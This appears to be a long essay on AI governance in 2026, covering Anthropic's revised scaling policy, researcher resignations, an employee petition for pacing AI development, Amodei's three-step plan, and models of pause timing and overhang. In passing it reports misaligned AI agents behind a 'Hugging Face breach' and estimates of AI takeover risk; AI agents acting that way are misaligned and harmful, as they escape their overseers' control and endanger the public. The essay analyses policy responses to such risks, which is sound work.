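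Even researchers who work inside an AI company may need governments to act, as Anthropic's safety policy suggests. In September 2023 the company promised that if its models reached certain abilities, it would introduce stricter safeguards before going further. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise included a commitment to pause. Anthropic suspected from the start that one company could not provide the strictest safeguards alone. It hoped that by the time it needed them, the world would see the danger and governments would help.

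In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that governments had moved slowly on AI and that the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic's own evidence was also less persuasive than it had hoped. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It also cited a RAND finding that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

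Anthropic separated the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it thought the whole industry should take. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explained the change by saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken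 its word, and that some concluded no company's safety promises were worth anything. Karnofsky is right about the text, but people wanted a promise they could rely on if competitors pressed on, and one that lapses in that situation can't help much.

In June Anthropic called for a system that would let governments and developers decide together when to slow down. heise online's *Skynet scenario* quotes the company as saying, "If such systems existed, we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause," provided that other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

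A company gives up little by making such an offer while the systems don't exist. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observed that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing only days before, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* doubted that the race could slow down at all, because the proposal amounts to extremely complex arms control. Anthropic itself had admitted that cheating would be tempting and easy to hide.

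### Leaving the companies

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was partly an attack on the argument for working inside AI companies. He had helped train new models there and had previously worked at OpenAI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. That reasoning is close to the argument for the pivotal act, with a large company in place of a small team. The Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) quotes him calling it a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

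Coxon also told *TIME* he thought others stayed because they had accepted that the race was happening and that the best they could do was put their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought everything might spiral out of control. Such pessimism can be partly self-fulfilling, because employees who think objecting is useless keep quiet, and executives and politicians then hear fewer objections.

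Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but when Coxon resigned, important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). One of them, Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he thought the risk from present models was low. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not on track to have one. The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public". Six people told the newspaper that some AI workers were now urging top executives to pause until there were proper safeguards.

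Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach. If he is right, hiring more careful people won't fix the problem, because the pressure comes from outside the company. Outside evaluators can at least tell the public when a company does too little on safety.

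Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, went further in October with *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers, many of whom learned from him or his work. He grants that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, because they can conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also admits that he once dismissed the danger because he needed to believe his work was harmless, and asks his readers to check whether they are doing the same.

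Like the insiders, Bengio does not expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies themselves are asking for it, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, which gives people somewhere else to work. Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it. Some governments seem willing to fund an alternative to the frontier companies before they are ready to restrain those companies.

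The obvious reply to Bengio is that less careful people will make the decisions if the most careful people leave. Those who leave would also give up some of their influence, since executives have more reason to listen to staff they might lose than to staff they have already lost. Coxon's resignation did help start talks on a safety bill in the Senate, which an internal complaint could not have done. But a twentieth resignation would probably attract much less attention than the first.

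### Planning for several levels of help

Researchers who are unsure how much governments will do can prepare for different levels of government action. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, sorts plans by how much political will they need. The less political will there is, the less time there is for safety work.

| Plan | What governments do | What companies do | Time for safety work |
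|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cooperate closely across borders | Develop more powerful AI slowly, with heavy investment in safety | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead | Use the lead for concentrated safety work | 1 to 3 years |
| C | Too little to matter much | The leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Too little to matter much | A small team inside the company gets a limited share of compute | Very little |

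Under Plan C, the company would quickly hand safety work over to AI systems, and Greenblatt warns that the result might be "janky". Plan E assumes even less will than Plan D.

The plans need different people. Plan A needs diplomats and experts on verification, and it leaves time for research that takes years to produce results. Someone who wants to help has to persuade officials in Washington under Plan B and the leaders of one company under Plan C. Under Plan D, a diplomat can do almost nothing, and the most useful people are the few employees who know which precautions take little effort and are worth asking for.

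Anthropic's revised policy looks much like Plan C, since it ties any pause to having a significant lead. Plan B would also require Washington to lengthen the American lead, perhaps by restricting chips further or protecting models from theft. If the lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, it would have to become two to six times as long.

Preparing for low political will can also help keep it low. If a handful of people show that they can make do with a small share of a company's compute, its executives have less reason to offer more. Plans made for one level of political will can also become outdated. Kokotajlo revised his published probabilities for a similar set of plans after a petition by AI workers in July 2026, having become substantially more hopeful that people would choose a careful course.

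### Asking for the means to slow down

The companies' employees published that petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It holds that no company or country will slow down alone, and that the world could not slow down together today even if it wanted to. The petition, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

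The request is narrow. It does not call for a slowdown now, specify what should trigger one or who should decide, or mention extinction. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it.

The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By early August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). One early count, which took staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Musk's xAI was absent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The petition is therefore better evidence of what the companies are willing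 to say than of a revolt among their staff, since an employee takes little risk by signing a statement that her chief executive has also signed.

Soares called the statement decent "by the standards of 2024" but thought it understated the danger. He wrote that if some engineers put a bridge's chance of collapsing at 2 to 20 per cent and others put it at 90 per cent, the authorities would close it at once. He also thought the security measures and oversight that the statement mentions would be useless once recursive self-improvement was properly under way, and that it should have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's version but said the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. That seems likely, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much support there is for a halt.

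Tim Fist pointed out that the petition does not say what governments should do and contains no evidence that would convince a legislator. He would start by giving government more expertise, requiring more disclosure and enforcing the export controls on chips. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted diplomacy to start as well, because it takes time. One of his readers expected the effort to fail because this administration does not want to give international bodies control over a military technology. The reader compared the signatories to the physicists who had built nuclear weapons but had little influence when they opposed them. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that public statements from credible people give policymakers cover to do things they otherwise could not.

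Some critics suspected the signatories of seeking regulatory capture or advertising their products. O'Callahan (2026), who also signed, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that every signatory he knew was sincere. He suspected that people preferred to imagine ulterior motives because the alternative was frightening.

Employees of the frontier companies had asked government to make a joint slowdown possible. Five weeks later, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together to eliminate the risk of catastrophe, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

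The petition shows what its signatories want from Washington but not what they expect to get. The 2024 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* recorded hopes, the February 2026 gathering recorded which work people wanted to expand, and MIRI's 2023 poll was about when AGI would arrive. None of these sources is a good measure of how much safety researchers expect governments to do, so it is hard to say whether the most vocal pessimists are typical.

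### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay adopted the petition's word "pace" and added a plan. He writes that he did not want a slowdown in 2023, when campaigners called for a pause, because it was not clear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from the ways current models misbehave, so he now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind mainly because of what researchers could now do with a delay, and he did not say that governments had become more reliable.

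He had two reasons for urgency. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face breach, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They would check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
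2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance without checks.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and that Amodei suggested discussing a worldwide "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. According to Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, Amodei also supported government-enforced pacing, or even a full pause.

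The first step would only let outsiders confirm that a company was keeping a promise to slow down, once it had made one. The slowing starts with the second step, and there the companies need the government even if they all agree. Antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, and a joint delay to new models could look like such an agreement. The Irish Times reported that the companies feared this. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Officials could promise not to prosecute, or they could impose the same limit on every company. Either way, a researcher who expects nothing from governments can't simply rely on an agreement between companies.

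Bengio gives little weight to what the company heads say. He, Altman and Amodei had all briefed the UN Security Council shortly before his October letter, and he found the other two speeches very similar to his own. But he wrote that Altman and Amodei had not acted like leaders who believed they had a choice, because they had kept racing towards recursive self-improvement.

Amodei's third step may conflict with his claim that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Although that promise may help persuade investors and American officials, China has little reason to help preserve an American lead. To get a global agreement, Washington might have to give up part of the advantage that Amodei says pacing would protect.

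## Whether a likely failure is still worth attempting

Even if governments will probably fail to coordinate on AI, that doesn't by itself mean nobody should work on policy. It would also have to be true that extra work on policy would change the outcome less than the same work spent on something else. Some people who expect governments to fail do conclude that policy work isn't worth doing. Amodei complained in June that political institutions were too slow for AI, but still asked them for new laws.

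### What extra work changes

In a hypothetical case, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent without an international agreement and 5 per cent with one. Campaigners could raise the chance of an agreement from 5 to 6 per cent. Because an agreement removes 15 percentage points of risk, their work would reduce the overall risk by 1 per cent of that, or 0.15 points.

The same group could instead do technical research that cuts the risk from 20 to 19.8 per cent, but only if there is no agreement. There is a 95 per cent chance of that, so the research reduces the expected risk by 0.19 percentage points. Research is only slightly better than campaigning, even though the agreement would still have a 94 per cent chance of failing after the campaign. If the group could raise the chance of an agreement by 1.3 percentage points instead of 1, campaigning would be better.

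If the chance of an agreement starts at 50 per cent, the research is needed only half the time.

| Chance of agreement before any extra work | Risk removed by policy work that adds one point | Risk removed by technical work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 points | 0.19 points |
| 25% | 0.15 points | 0.15 points |
| 50% | 0.15 points | 0.10 points |

Pessimism about governments favours research here because it makes the research more likely to be needed, but it does not change the value of the policy work. Successful research, however, would make the policy work less valuable. If researchers cut the risk without an agreement to 10 per cent, an agreement would remove only 5 percentage points of risk, and campaigners who made an agreement one point more likely would reduce the overall risk by 0.05 points.

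The table probably overstates the case for policy work in one respect, because it is harder to raise the chance of an agreement by a point when that chance is tiny than when it is about even. Going from 5 to 6 per cent multiplies the odds by about 1.2. If the same work always multiplied the odds by that much, it would raise a 50 per cent chance to nearly 55, reducing risk by about 0.7 points, but it would raise a 0.5 per cent chance only to about 0.6, reducing risk by less than 0.02 points. Someone who thinks an agreement is nearly impossible therefore has a reason to work on something else, but someone who thinks it merely unlikely still has to calculate whether the work is worthwhile.

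The example also assumes that research is useless once there is an agreement, but most proposed agreements are meant to allow more time for research. If the research also cut the remaining 5 per cent to 4.8 per cent, it would be worth 0.20 points whether or not governments reached an agreement.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under the plan with the most political will and 75 per cent under the one with the least. With a gap that wide, even a small increase in political will could be very valuable. He still thinks effort is best aimed at Plans C and D, where governments do little, which makes sense if those situations are much more likely.

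### Grace's charge of a double standard

Grace thinks many safety researchers never worked out whether trying to slow AI down was worthwhile. In her 2022 essay she complained that in technical alignment "mountainous challenges are met with enthusiasm for mountainous efforts", while the same people treated the difficulty of slowing AI down as a reason to stop considering it. She imagines them trying for about 15 years to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, giving up, and then calling it delusional to try to coordinate a lot of people.

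She calls this a "can't do attitude" and compares it to a friend who won't come to the beach because a package is due, it might be windy and a jacket needs washing. If Yudkowsky had treated alignment that way in 2005, she writes, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up. She also suspects people of rounding small quantities to zero, treating a temporary delay as no delay and a law that would miss one dangerous project as worthless.

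One reply is that people have different skills, and a good machine-learning researcher may well be a poor lobbyist. Shah, answering Grace, said that his limited resources seemed better spent on good alignment techniques than on trying to prevent AGI, though he added that this was specific to him. That reasoning can justify one researcher's choice to do technical work, but it doesn't extend to a whole field, which can recruit lawyers and diplomats. People outside the field can also lobby governments.

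Another reply is that technical researchers can often find out within weeks whether a method works on today's models, while campaigners may never learn whether a meeting changed a senator's mind. This is true, but researchers can't test their methods on a superintelligence and campaigners can't test a treaty under strain, and those are the cases that matter most. The record since 2020 doesn't obviously favour technical work either. MIRI says its main research programme failed, and its forecast that politicians would ignore the danger was too pessimistic.

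Miles Brundage, then working on policy at OpenAI, had a different complaint about Grace's essay. He thought it grouped together very different measures, many of which were already happening and didn't really count as slowing AI down. He believed a shortage of good ideas and people to carry them out was mostly what held safety back at the time, so companies could show much more restraint without seriously harming their interests. If he was right, the milder measures never faced enormous odds, and only a halt needs the kind of ambition Grace was asking for.

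### Pessimism that makes itself true

A forecast about governments can also change what governments do. Grace's small game with a 50 per cent risk of disaster is an assurance game. In this game, an official who thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the rival is building expects to lose 1.5 by holding back and 1.75 by building, so she holds back. If an expert then tells her that coordination with this rival is hopeless, and her estimate rises to 25 per cent, she expects to lose 2.5 by holding back and 2.25 by building, so she builds. The rival notices and builds too, which makes the expert's forecast look correct.

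Chatham House, a British think tank, has written that geopolitical change, weak institutions and the imbalance between governments and companies make cooperation on AI "near impossible". That may describe the obstacles fairly, but it also gives officials a respectable reason not to try. Grace argued in *TIME* in 2023 that talking about AI as an arms race strengthens the belief that people have to race. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* similarly argues that American companies' lobbying creates "a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition".

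According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, some of the people who spread the gloomy forecast benefit from it because they want government contracts or looser regulation, though others sincerely believe it. The article quotes Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, as saying that in Washington you can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

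Experts should still say what they believe. An expert who puts the chance of a deal at 5 per cent should say so, and can add what would raise it. Giving that estimate is more accurate and more useful than calling a deal impossible.

If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, though, optimism about the rival changes nothing, because each side gains by building whatever the other does.

Bessent's remark that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" fits an assurance game, but Trump's comments fit it much less well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported that Trump rejected the idea within two days of Amodei's essay. He said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and he denied that robots would take over the world. A president who believes that would probably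 carry on even if China stopped. Campaigners would have to change his mind about the danger first, because evidence of China's good faith won't move him until then.

### Plans for a crisis, and deals that don't last

Chatham House also expects that durable rules for AI may emerge only after a crisis. If so, somebody has to write them beforehand. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) makes this case for *AI 2040*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. It cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. The scenario is "a recommendation, not a prediction", though the group thinks it "plausible enough to aim for". In it, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

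The story simply assumes a wise American government. It does offer a reason why China would agree, which is that a country losing a race gains from an enforced tie.

An agreement can also fail after it is signed, and Astral Codex Ten predicts that most eventually would. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The scenario therefore has the two countries act quickly and finish what they need to do within a decade or two. A deal that collapses after five years still provides five extra years, and Grace thinks that even one or two could matter a lot. Safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change very fast, as it did about the pandemic in February 2020.

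### How trying can backfire

The argument so far has assumed that a failed campaign does nothing worse than waste its budget, but a campaign can also backfire. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of raising the probability of an agreement from 5 to 6 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance of provoking a backlash that reduces it to zero. The average probability is then 4.8 per cent, which is lower than if nobody had campaigned. Pessimists have less to lose from a backlash, because they think an agreement is very unlikely anyway. Kokotajlo relies on the same reasoning when he replies to Tabarrok that you operate on a patient who will probably die anyway.

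The September call for a slowdown provoked a backlash in both the US and China. Trump called it "a hoax", and Sacks said it smacked of regulatory capture. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that China's state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Beijing had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto concluded that the slowdown wasn't going to happen. But the backlash did not stop the two governments from agreeing later that month to set up their AI dialogue.

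A campaign can also result in a poor law. Congress rarely returns to a subject soon after legislating on it, so a weak law may take away the chance to pass a strong one, and it does more damage if it also overrides state rules. Grace is less worried about clumsy rules. She points out that ignorant regulation slows things down every day, usually by accident, and that obstructing an activity takes much less understanding than making it go well.

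She is probably right that clumsy rules would slow AI down, but slower development is not always safer. Shah objected that limits might restrict the companies with safety teams and miss those that deny they are building anything dangerous. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives another reason. In his model, a company faces some risk every month it operates a powerful system and each time it builds a stronger one. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down only adds months of exposure. In that case, one rule that reserves most compute for customers and safety research delays the final system by a year and raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

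### Unused compute

The best-known technical objection to a pause is that it would create an "overhang". Chip factories would keep running during the pause, so developers would have far more compute when it ended, and AI might improve in a sudden jump. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and Gan notes that Bostrom lists an overhang among the dangers.

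In Gan's model, a company moving at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan first assumes that nobody learns anything about safety during a pause. Even so, pausing for a year at the very start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points. The early system is not very dangerous to keep running, and the company's compute doubles every six months, so after the pause it has four times as much and moves faster through the stages at which its systems are most dangerous. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company is then running a dangerous system while it waits.

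This result depends on the assumption that the danger of building a stronger system comes from the size of the improvement, not its speed. People who worry about an overhang think speed itself is dangerous. If they are right, the rapid catch-up after a pause could make even an early pause harmful. The numbers are also based on forecasters' judgements, since nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

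The jump is avoidable if the limits don't end all at once. After a year's wait, the company could repeat its original path at the original speed with an eighth of its compute instead of half. In one version of the model, it spends the first year entirely on safety research and then puts all its spare compute into more safety research. The risk falls from 75 per cent to 2 per cent if that research is as productive as in Gan's main estimate. But customers would get nothing for 30 months, and somebody would have to enforce the speed limit after the pause, when the pressure to catch up would be greatest.

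The limits would also have to be broad. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that if advanced AI is already close, pausing only software improvements can make the later jump in capabilities bigger, because money and better hardware keep accumulating. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would reduce this risk by restricting training, research and better chips together. A narrow moratorium on large training runs would be easier to negotiate but more likely to backfire in this way.

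### Goodwill and allies

Before 2023 many safety researchers feared losing the goodwill of AI developers. Grace quoted Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, who predicted that an attempt to slow AI through regulation would fail and lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". She replied that most developers don't want to destroy the world either, so asking for caution is a way of cooperating with them. She also objected to calling such requests "defection". If the fear is that developers will retaliate, she wrote, people should say so, and someone outside the safety community could make the request instead.

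Her side of this argument has held up better. By September 2026 more than 1,300 people, most of them employees of AI companies, had asked for the means to slow down, and the heads of the leading companies had publicly backed the idea. The break that Byrnes feared did not happen, though these people may have been more willing to listen because safety researchers had spent years being polite to them.

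A later reviewer of Grace's essay had a different misgiving. The reviewer thought that most of her arguments were good and that the essay had probably been very influential, since many people began to support slowing AI down around the time it appeared. But the reviewer felt that their case for doing so was often more rhetorical than honest. Technological progress has been the main source of human success, so anyone who wants to stop a technology needs an unusually strong reason. The arguments that won support were mostly about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and the effect on romantic relationships, and these would count against many harmless technologies too.

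The reader felt tempted to join forces with people who cared about those things but not about extinction, and thought an alliance was probably a good idea. The difficulty was keeping one's own beliefs separate from those of one's allies. An alliance can also change what a campaign achieves. Opponents of data centres may have helped elect the Congress that meets in January, and a law that satisfied them could leave the training of dangerous models unregulated.
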